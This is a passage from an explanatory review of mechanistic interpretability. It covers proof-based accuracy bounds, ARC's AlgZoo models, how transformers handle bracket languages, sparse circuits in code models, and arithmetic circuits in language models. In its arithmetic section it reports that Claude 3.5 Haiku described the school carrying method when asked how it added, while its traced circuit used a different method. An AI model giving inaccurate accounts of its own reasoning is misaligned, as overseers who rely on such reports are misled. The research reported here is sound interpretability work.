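| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and computing it takes very little compute. A bound of 2,732 allows an error as large as the effect of raising a number by about 390, but two numbers in a list can differ by at most 63. Gross and colleagues found a better method that lowers the bound to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, but the version of it that needs the least compute gives 97.

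The bounds are loose because random errors mostly cancel, but the proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they do. It has to allow for every error pushing in the same direction at every multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, understanding the algorithm better won't tighten the bounds, because the looseness comes from the part of the weights that doesn't implement any algorithm.

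The same difficulty appears in pretrained models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derives a bound on how much one attention head's output can change when one token's vector changes. The bound held at all twelve places where the paper tested it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The paper does not run this test on the bound chained through several layers, which it calls likely loose.

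### Later proofs

Later work has extended the method to other small models. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved bounds for networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes an MLP, a component the max-of-K model lacks. Group operations and modular addition both have finite sets of inputs with known answers.

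In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to replace this manual work with a general method for turning a trained crosscoder into a proof. Its bounds for the whole model are vacuous. Part of the error responsible arises when several features act on the same neuron, because the proof tracks only the strongest feature and has to bound the rest.

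The paper therefore adds a training penalty that pushes each neuron's input onto a single feature. With the penalty, the strongest feature's average share of that input rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructs the model's activations almost as well as before. The penalty removes some of the slack, but not enough of it.

Other proofs assume less about their inputs. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that a fixed string "overwhelms" a model, meaning that the model's output stays the same whatever text follows the string, up to a set length. The theorem covers every such continuation, so it doesn't require assigning probabilities to inputs or defining correct answers. They tested the algorithm on a one-layer transformer with an MLP and layer normalisation, which is closer to a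 real language model than the max-of-K model is. But the theorem shows only that the model ignores certain text, a much narrower claim than that it answers well.

The single-input certificates in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also need no distribution, and they work at the scale of pretrained models. So far, researchers have proved useful accuracy bounds over whole distributions only for tiny task-trained models. The results for larger models cover a single layer or the neighborhood of a single input.

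### Simple inputs, unexplained models

In January 2026, ARC, which had funded the max-of-K work, released *AlgZoo*, a set of even smaller models that it mostly can't explain. The models have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks with numbers. In the family ARC has studied longest, the model must find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so the input distribution is fully known and has a simple formula.

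These models are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small vector h after each:

new h = ReLU(A · old h + B · input)

A and B are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into one logit per position.

ARC wants a "mechanistic estimate" of each model's accuracy, calculated from the weights but not guaranteed to be a lower bound. The estimate passes ARC's practical test if its average squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. A stricter test, for full understanding, adds up, in bits, all the coincidences that had to be checked in the explanation or were left unexplained. The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

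| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood, and the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood, and no estimate matches sampling |

For the 10-parameter model, the difference between the two logits is a linear function of the inputs within each of six wedges that meet at zero. In four of the wedges, it is enough to check which of two coefficients is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. The model is therefore wrong only in a sliver between its dividing line and the correct one. With two independent, normally distributed inputs, every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is the sliver's share of a full circle, about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of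 lists to do as well. The checks add up to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the selection in training.

This approach quickly becomes impractical because the number of linear regions grows exponentially as the model processes more numbers. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to keep the calculation manageable.

In the 432-parameter model, ARC has worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One of them approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC hasn't worked out. ARC also used the idea behind the five neurons to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but this hand-built network doesn't explain why the trained one reaches 95.3%.

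Sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate the model's accuracy. Running the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points (one standard error). To match sampling, another method must be as accurate with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the model with noise added to the weights. ARC says it would consider success on most of the larger models a major breakthrough.

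The cubic proof for the max-of-K model would also fail this test. Its 95.3% bound is certain, but as an estimate of accuracy it is off by 4.6 points, while testing the model on 100 random lists would typically give an estimate within about 0.3 points.

ARC still expects methods that use a model's structure to outperform sampling for very rare events. In its example, an output occurs only if three independent conditions all hold. Sampling the output directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply them, using about 3 million samples in all. Finding such structure in a trained network is the hard part, and a complete description of the inputs hasn't been enough to find it in the 432-parameter model.

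## What do bracket languages show about models of real text?

Researchers can specify lists of numbers completely, but these lists lack the nested phrases found in text. Bracket strings have nesting and can still be specified completely. Researchers have studied them in theory, in small task-trained models and in models trained on real program code, so some of the lessons from brackets have been tested on something closer to natural text.

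### Dyck languages

A Dyck language with k types of bracket contains every string that this grammar can build:

X → nothing, or X → (ᵢ X )ᵢ X for any bracket type i

The second option always adds an opening bracket together with its matching closing bracket, so the finished string balances. For example, using the second option three times turns X into "(X)X", then "([X]X)X", then "([X]{X}X)X", and replacing every remaining X with nothing gives "([]{})".

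A program can check a string by reading it from left to right with a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks only at one end, called the top. The program adds each opening bracket to the top. Each closing bracket must match the bracket on top, which the program then removes.

| Symbol read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ( | ( | 1 | ) |
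| [ | ( [ | 2 | ] |
| ] | ( | 1 | ) |
| { | ( { | 2 | } |
| } | ( | 1 | ) |
| ) | empty | 0 | none |

The depth is the height of the stack, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Many papers use a bounded Dyck language, which allows only strings whose depth never exceeds a limit D. The string in the table is allowed only if D is at least 2.

English has similar nesting. In "The dogs that the cat chases bark", the verb "chases" agrees with "cat" and "bark" agrees with "dogs", so one pair sits inside the other. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of agreement to motivate the study of brackets, and cites linguistic work showing that such nesting rarely goes more than three levels deep. Brackets are also a useful choice mathematically, because every context-free language,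 a class that includes the core syntax of most programming languages, can be obtained from a Dyck language by two standard operations.

Brackets are useful in experiments because the string so far determines the only legal closing bracket, however far back its partner is. Researchers can also vary length, depth and the number of bracket types separately.

The grammar doesn't fully determine the next symbol, because another opening bracket is usually legal too. Some papers therefore score models only on closing brackets. Others use a much stricter test, in which the model must predict every legal next symbol at every position in the string.

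### What transformers can do in theory

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved limits for two kinds of attention. With hard attention, a head takes information only from the position with the highest score. With soft attention, which real language models use, it takes a weighted average over all positions.

No transformer with hard attention can recognise balanced strings of every length, even with a single type of bracket. Hahn's proof fixes some of the symbols so that they capture every head's attention. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. In a long enough string, whether the brackets balance also depends on symbols that don't affect the output, so the network must get some cases wrong.

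For soft attention, Hahn showed that changing one symbol among n changes the final activation by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But one symbol can determine the answer. If the last unmatched bracket is "(", the next closing bracket must be ")", and changing the "(" to "[" changes the answer to "]". In very long strings, the model can't give very different probabilities in the two cases, so its loss stays above the best possible loss by at least some constant. This does not limit accuracy in the same way. A model that gave the right bracket a probability of 50.1% and the wrong one 49.9% would have a poor loss, but its top prediction would still be correct every time.

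Yao and colleagues showed that a hard-attention network can recognise Dyck strings when nesting depth is limited. For strings nested at most D deep, their construction uses D + 1 layers. Each layer matches and cancels the innermost remaining bracket pairs, so the next layer can match the pairs around them.

Their soft-attention network needs only two layers. In the first, each position attends evenly to everything before it and computes its depth. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the average over i symbols is depth/i. In the second, the position uses its depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, whose type determines the legal closing bracket. Layer normalisation avoids Hahn's limit by magnifying small differences. Longer strings require more numerical precision, but the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length.

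Hahn took the limits to suggest that a model can approximate natural language well even if it is too weak for the formal languages of theoretical linguistics. Yao and colleagues respond that brackets with bounded nesting depth are the better comparison, since people rarely nest deeply. If so, the impossibility results have little bearing on ordinary sentences. The constructions are also limited evidence about trained models, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

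In Yao and colleagues' experiments, whether trained models could handle longer strings depended heavily on how they represented position. Two standard methods generalised poorly, while using a single number, the position divided by the length, gave near-perfect accuracy. A model that fails on long bracket strings may therefore have trouble with position rather than nesting.

### Good accuracy without stack-like attention

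If a model had learned the two-layer construction, each closing bracket in its second layer would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Researchers call this stack-like attention because that bracket is on top of the stack.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found this pattern in two-layer models with four heads per layer. They trained the models on strings of up to 50 symbols, with or without an extra symbol marking the start. For two types of bracket, the results were:

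| Model | Stack-like attention at training lengths | Accuracy, 76–100 symbols | Accuracy, 102–126 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With start symbol | In every string | 93.3% | 58.8% |
| Without start symbol | In almost no strings | 14.5% | Close to 0% |

Both models were close to perfect on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, so even in this study, a model could do well on familiar lengths without stack-like attention. The model with stack-like attention did better on longer strings, but the models also differed in whether they had a start symbol, which gives a head a position to attend to when the stack is empty.

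To find out how common stack-like attention is, Wen and colleagues then trained many two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two types of bracket, a depth limit of 4 and fewer than 28 symbols. Most of these models did not have stack-like attention, despite their high accuracy on closing brackets. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of models with different random seeds was 2.2, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

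Their theory explains how this is possible. They consider a two-layer model whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a model must satisfy a balance condition to predict optimally at every length. This condition requires the two brackets in any matched pair to cancel in the second layer's attention sum. The gap between their attention scores must therefore be the same whichever bracket is attending to them, or a pair that cancelled for one position wouldn't cancel for another.

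The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a string, which never changes the right continuation. But if each pair left a remainder of 0.01, for example, a thousand pairs would leave 10, which would outweigh a contribution of 1 from the unmatched bracket that determines the answer. A second theorem shows that remainders must be small in models that are only close to optimal on strings of a limited length.

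Many attention patterns satisfy the balance condition, including a completely uniform one. Take the string "([]", and suppose that "(" contributes the vector a, "[" contributes b and "]" contributes −b. With equal attention to all three, the sum is proportional to

a + b − b = a

The MLP can then determine that the unmatched bracket is round. Wen and colleagues proved that a model with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length, and the models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate. The attention pattern of such a model is the same for every string of a given length, so it contains no information about the brackets. That information is in the vectors that attention moves, and the MLP reads it from them.

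Models that violated the balance condition more also tended to be less accurate when Wen and colleagues tested them on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. They then added a training penalty for changing the prediction when extra matched pairs appear at the front of the string, which reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. In this case, a property of the whole computation was more useful than the appearance of a single attention head.

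Attention patterns alone are not enough to identify a model's algorithm, because they show where information comes from but not what information moves or how later layers use it. Individual weight matrices are similarly limited as evidence. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers that compute different functions can share any chosen weight matrix.

This warning applies to pretrained models more readily than the frequencies do. If several attention patterns can solve a task as simple as bracket matching, there is no reason to assume that an attention pattern in a larger model identifies its algorithm. But the fact that most of these small models lacked stack-like attention doesn't show how often pretrained models have it. The warning also concerns methods that examine components in isolation, so it has less force against circuits like Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, which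 is supported by ablation as well as attention patterns.

Even among small bracket models, the result depends on the set-up. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and the second layer did learn to attend to the last unmatched bracket. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. To keep every unmatched bracket in one sum, a model needs a separate direction for each type at each depth. That would take 8 directions in the 50-dimensional vectors of Wen and colleagues' main experiment, but 200 in the 32-dimensional vectors Friedman and colleagues used.

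### Simplified models on new brackets and real code

Researchers often simplify a model's internal vectors before interpreting them. Friedman and colleagues had a recognisable algorithm to work with, so they could ask whether a simplified model that behaves like the original on familiar inputs still does so on unfamiliar ones.

An attention score comes from two vectors, a query at the position that attends and a key at the position it attends to. Friedman and colleagues compressed the second layer's keys and queries to a few dimensions, using SVD on 1,000 training strings. Separately, they sent all of each position's attention to its highest-scoring target, a change that doesn't depend on data.

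They tested both versions on three kinds of string: those whose structure appeared in training, those with a new structure, and those nested at least as deeply as the training limit of 10. A string's structure is the order of its opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Keys and queries compressed | All attention on one position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
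| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement with only four dimensions | Close match |
| New structures | Near-perfect | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Greater depth | About 75% | Clearly worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Someone who studied only the four-dimensional version would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't handle new structures. The version with all attention on one position made the model look slightly more capable at greater depths than it was. That version had passed the test on new structures, so success on one kind of unfamiliar input didn't guarantee success on another.

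Friedman and colleagues repeated the compression test on human-written code. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They compressed the keys and queries of one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, including only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

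The compressed versions matched the original less well on the new programming languages than on Java. This is the same kind of failure as with brackets, but in models trained on natural text. Greater nesting depth made no noticeable difference in Java, though it had mattered a lot for the bracket strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that bracket types in human-written code correlate with other features of the context. If so, the model has other clues about which bracket to write, and damage to one head matters less.

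Agreement fell more for closing brackets and for names copied from earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. For copied names, compressing one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on another language. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

Simplifications can therefore fail on new inputs in code models, as they did in bracket models, but the bracket results were a poor predictor of which new inputs would cause failures. These code models were still small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is for complete circuits in large language models.

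### Brackets in a model trained on Python

A more direct approach is to look for a bracket circuit in a model trained on real code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that still performed each one well. The prompts were constructed, but the ablation used natural text, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average value over the Python training data. Wang and colleagues had averaged over their own templates. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same training loss.

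One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

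Another task is to finish a Python list with "]" if it is flat, or "]]" if it is nested. To estimate depth, one head in the circuit averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The first step resembles the one in Yao and colleagues' construction. But as described, the circuit doesn't match opening brackets with closing ones, so it isn't a general method for parsing brackets.

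This description predicts two kinds of failure. Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which the model answers "]]" if the average is above 0.075:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | "]]", wrong |
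| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |

When the researchers tested both predictions, the model failed in both ways. The failure on long lists occurred in the full model, with nothing ablated, so the rest of the network did not make up for the circuit's weakness. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The explanation correctly predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence that it captures something real about the model. These tests don't measure how often the mistakes happen in ordinary code, since the researchers designed the inputs to cause them.

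It is less clear that each part of a circuit has the same role in all Python code. The researchers checked the nodes in the quotation-mark circuit against the training data, and only some had exactly the same meaning everywhere. The four main components of that circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The researchers thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without prompts made for the task.

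*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse coding model of this kind. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an explanation that passes the paper's tests, far more than in dense models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight that helps close brackets may also have other roles.

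Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, which makes this method impractical for the largest models. To partly get around this, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

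### Training on brackets before text

Brackets can also be useful as training data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained language models briefly on formal languages, a stage they call "pre-pretraining", and then on ordinary web text. An earlier paper, *Injecting structural hints* (2023), pretrained models on nested brackets to study how they learn language.

The most helpful language was a shuffled Dyck language, in which every bracket needs a partner but pairs may cross, so "([)]" is allowed. A model can handle it by counting each type of bracket separately, whereas strict nesting also requires tracking the order in which brackets opened. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that a useful formal language should have hierarchical structure and that transformers should be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings.

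In the largest experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on web text. It needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model trained only on text (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion). Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

Experiments with a smaller model, of 160 million parameters, help to explain the gain:

- Starting with random strings made the final model worse than starting with nothing, so it isn't enough to train on just any data first.
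- An extra stage of web text helped less than either strict or shuffled brackets with many types.
- Strings that copied the short-range statistics of the shuffled brackets, but not the rule, also helped less than the real thing.
- Too much bracket training was harmful. The best amount of shuffled brackets was the smallest that Hu and colleagues tried, at 500 training steps.

Bracket training also improved average accuracy on a grammar test of minimal pairs, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". But models that had never seen brackets did better on some parts of the test.

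To find out what the models had kept from the first stage, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the whole model on text, and then ablated the other half. The remaining heads did much better on both text and grammar than random sets of the same size, and better than the half that mattered less for brackets. They did not match the full model, so the other heads were useful too.

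Here, the trained weights transfer from constructed inputs to natural text. The heads that mattered for brackets stayed important when the model learned English. Their function may have changed, because the experiment measures how much the heads matter and doesn't trace what they compute. It also doesn't show whether a model trained only on text would develop similar heads. To test that, researchers could find the heads that such a model uses on bracket prompts and then ablate them on ordinary sentences.

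## Do arithmetic circuits describe how language models calculate?

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison than brackets do, because researchers have traced addition both in small models trained only on addition and in language models trained on text. They can therefore check whether the algorithm found in the small models also appears in the language models.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 wraps around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model first memorised those pairs, and got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

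The trained network places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. To add two numbers it has to add their angles, which it can do by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For k = 14, each step of 1 moves 14/113 of the way round the circle. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn (140.2°) and 50 is at 22/113 (70.1°). The identity gives

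(−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) ≈ −0.86

which is the cosine of 66/113 of a turn. The right answer, 37, is also at 66/113 of a turn.

The network then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is right. At a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies. With equal weights (the real ones differ), three of the candidates for 100 + 50 score as follows:

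| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

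Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to analyze training, and found that the loss calculated from the five frequencies alone started falling well before the model's performance on new pairs suddenly improved. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of "progress measure" most completely. Nanda and colleagues warn that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

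### Proving what the MLP does

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains this step for a related model that adds modulo 59. This model always gives the two numbers equal attention, so it can only average their positions on the circle. The average points halfway between them, at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle.

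It does this by approximating an integral. Each neuron has its own angle φ and supplies one thin rectangle under a curve. With enough rectangles, the total approaches

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where the integral runs over a full turn and k now includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side is again largest at the correct answer.

The paper proves an upper bound on this approximation's error over all inputs, and the computation required grows linearly with the number of neurons. For the four frequencies in the main model, the proved bounds on relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70 (a bound of 1 or more would be useless), while the true error is 0.03 to 0.05. The paper also reports on 150 more models trained with other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had the expected match between input and output frequencies, and the approximation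 was accurate for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 models.

This proof bounds the error of a single step inside the network, whereas the max-of-K proofs bound the model's accuracy. The models get all 59² = 3,481 pairs right, so the proof only tests the explanation.

The outputs alone would have suggested the wrong algorithm. Averaging gives a weak signal when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. The model compensates with a second set of frequencies, twice the main ones. As a result, the formula for Nanda and colleagues' multiplying algorithm explains 98% of the variance in the model's logits, while the formula for averaging explains 86%.

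### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of each model then compute the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this computation, but roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter only for that operator.

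Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Suppose other neurons raise the logits of numbers ending in 8. Together, the two rules would favour 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule favouring results from 140 to 160 would pick out 158, without any one neuron determining the answer.

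Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. The matching was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if the rule fitted about 60% of the prompts that most strongly activated it.

Ablation gives better evidence that the rules matter. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain its mistakes. On the prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

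### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that language models use something like the small model's algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The prompts included extra instructions because the models did much worse when given only the sum.

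In all three models, a number's internal vector is close to a combination of nine quantities: the number itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix, because a line and a circle together make a helix. The numbers 14 and 24 are at the same point on the period-10 circle because they end in the same digit, but they are at different points on the period-100 circle and the line.

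"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's vector with the helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the real vector. So the helix keeps most of the information that GPT-J needs for addition.

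They propose that attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. They suspect that the combining step uses the trigonometric identity above, but this remains a hypothesis because they couldn't isolate that step.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" and "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" both study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule about remainders in the first paper's account. In the second's, it reads the period-10 circle, which represents a number's last digit. Similarly, a wave with period 100 is positive for about 50 numbers in a row, so a neuron that follows it could look like it applies a rule about a range.

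Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about whether the neurons carry out one coordinated calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a helix-based formula and kept roughly 75% of the performance they got with the real values. That is impressive for such a simple formula, but leaves about a quarter unexplained. The helix also did worse than the nine-dimensional summary on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied all four operators, regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism.

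Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their algorithm may be one of several that a model uses together. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### What month is six months after August?

Ordinary sums are an imperfect test of whether the small model's algorithm carries over to language models, because they don't wrap round as months do. Language models also represent the months in a circle, so if the algorithm carries over, a model should find the month six months after August by rotating half a turn around a circle of 12.

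In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The best evidence comes from patching between tasks at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from a question about August into a plain sum, tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. If the model had already converted 14 to 2, for February, the patch should have produced 2. Over 60% of these month-to-sum patches gave the predicted number, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches.

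The model often computes the right sum even when it gets the month wrong. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", but patching from that question can produce 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10. When the model answered a month question wrongly, patching revealed the right sum 63% of the time. On these questions, the model seems to have trouble converting the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Removing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them makes the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

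| Property of the small model | In Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- |
| Sines and cosines represent numbers | Present |
| Groups of neurons share a period | Present |
| Every circle fits the task's modulus | Absent, because the periods suit decimal numbers even in questions about months |
| The calculation wraps round as it adds | Absent, because the model adds first and converts afterwards |

The small model was therefore useful for deciding what to look for in Llama, but it poorly predicted the algorithm Llama uses. A likely reason is the difference in training data. The small model was trained on only one modulus, while Llama was trained on text full of decimal numbers and can reuse ordinary addition for many tasks. Llama can't reliably do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

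These results cover one model and a few question formats. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, or questions that count backwards, such as "Which month is four months before July?"

### Sums that don't look like sums

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses part of an addition circuit when it processes ordinary text (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They studied a substitute model that replaces Haiku's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which others on a single prompt.

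On "36 + 59", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get roughly 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. The reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for that conversation contained the same two-path features as before, so the reply did not describe the method they had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate through a separate process. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about its circuits.

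They also looked for text in which the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active. Much of it contained no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end, at minute 45.
- In a table of costs, each entry was higher than the last by a roughly constant amount.
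- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

In the citation example, replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

A feature that Lindsey and colleagues found on a bare sum does the same job in a citation, which is direct evidence of transfer from a constructed prompt to natural text. In the citation, the model first has to work out that addition is needed and which numbers to add, and how it does this is still unknown. Lindsey and colleagues also started from text in which the feature was active, so their examples don't show how often the model uses the feature when predicting numbers in text, or what the model does when it doesn't use the feature.

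Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are a biased sample. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain how the model selects which numbers to bring together.

### Word problems and code

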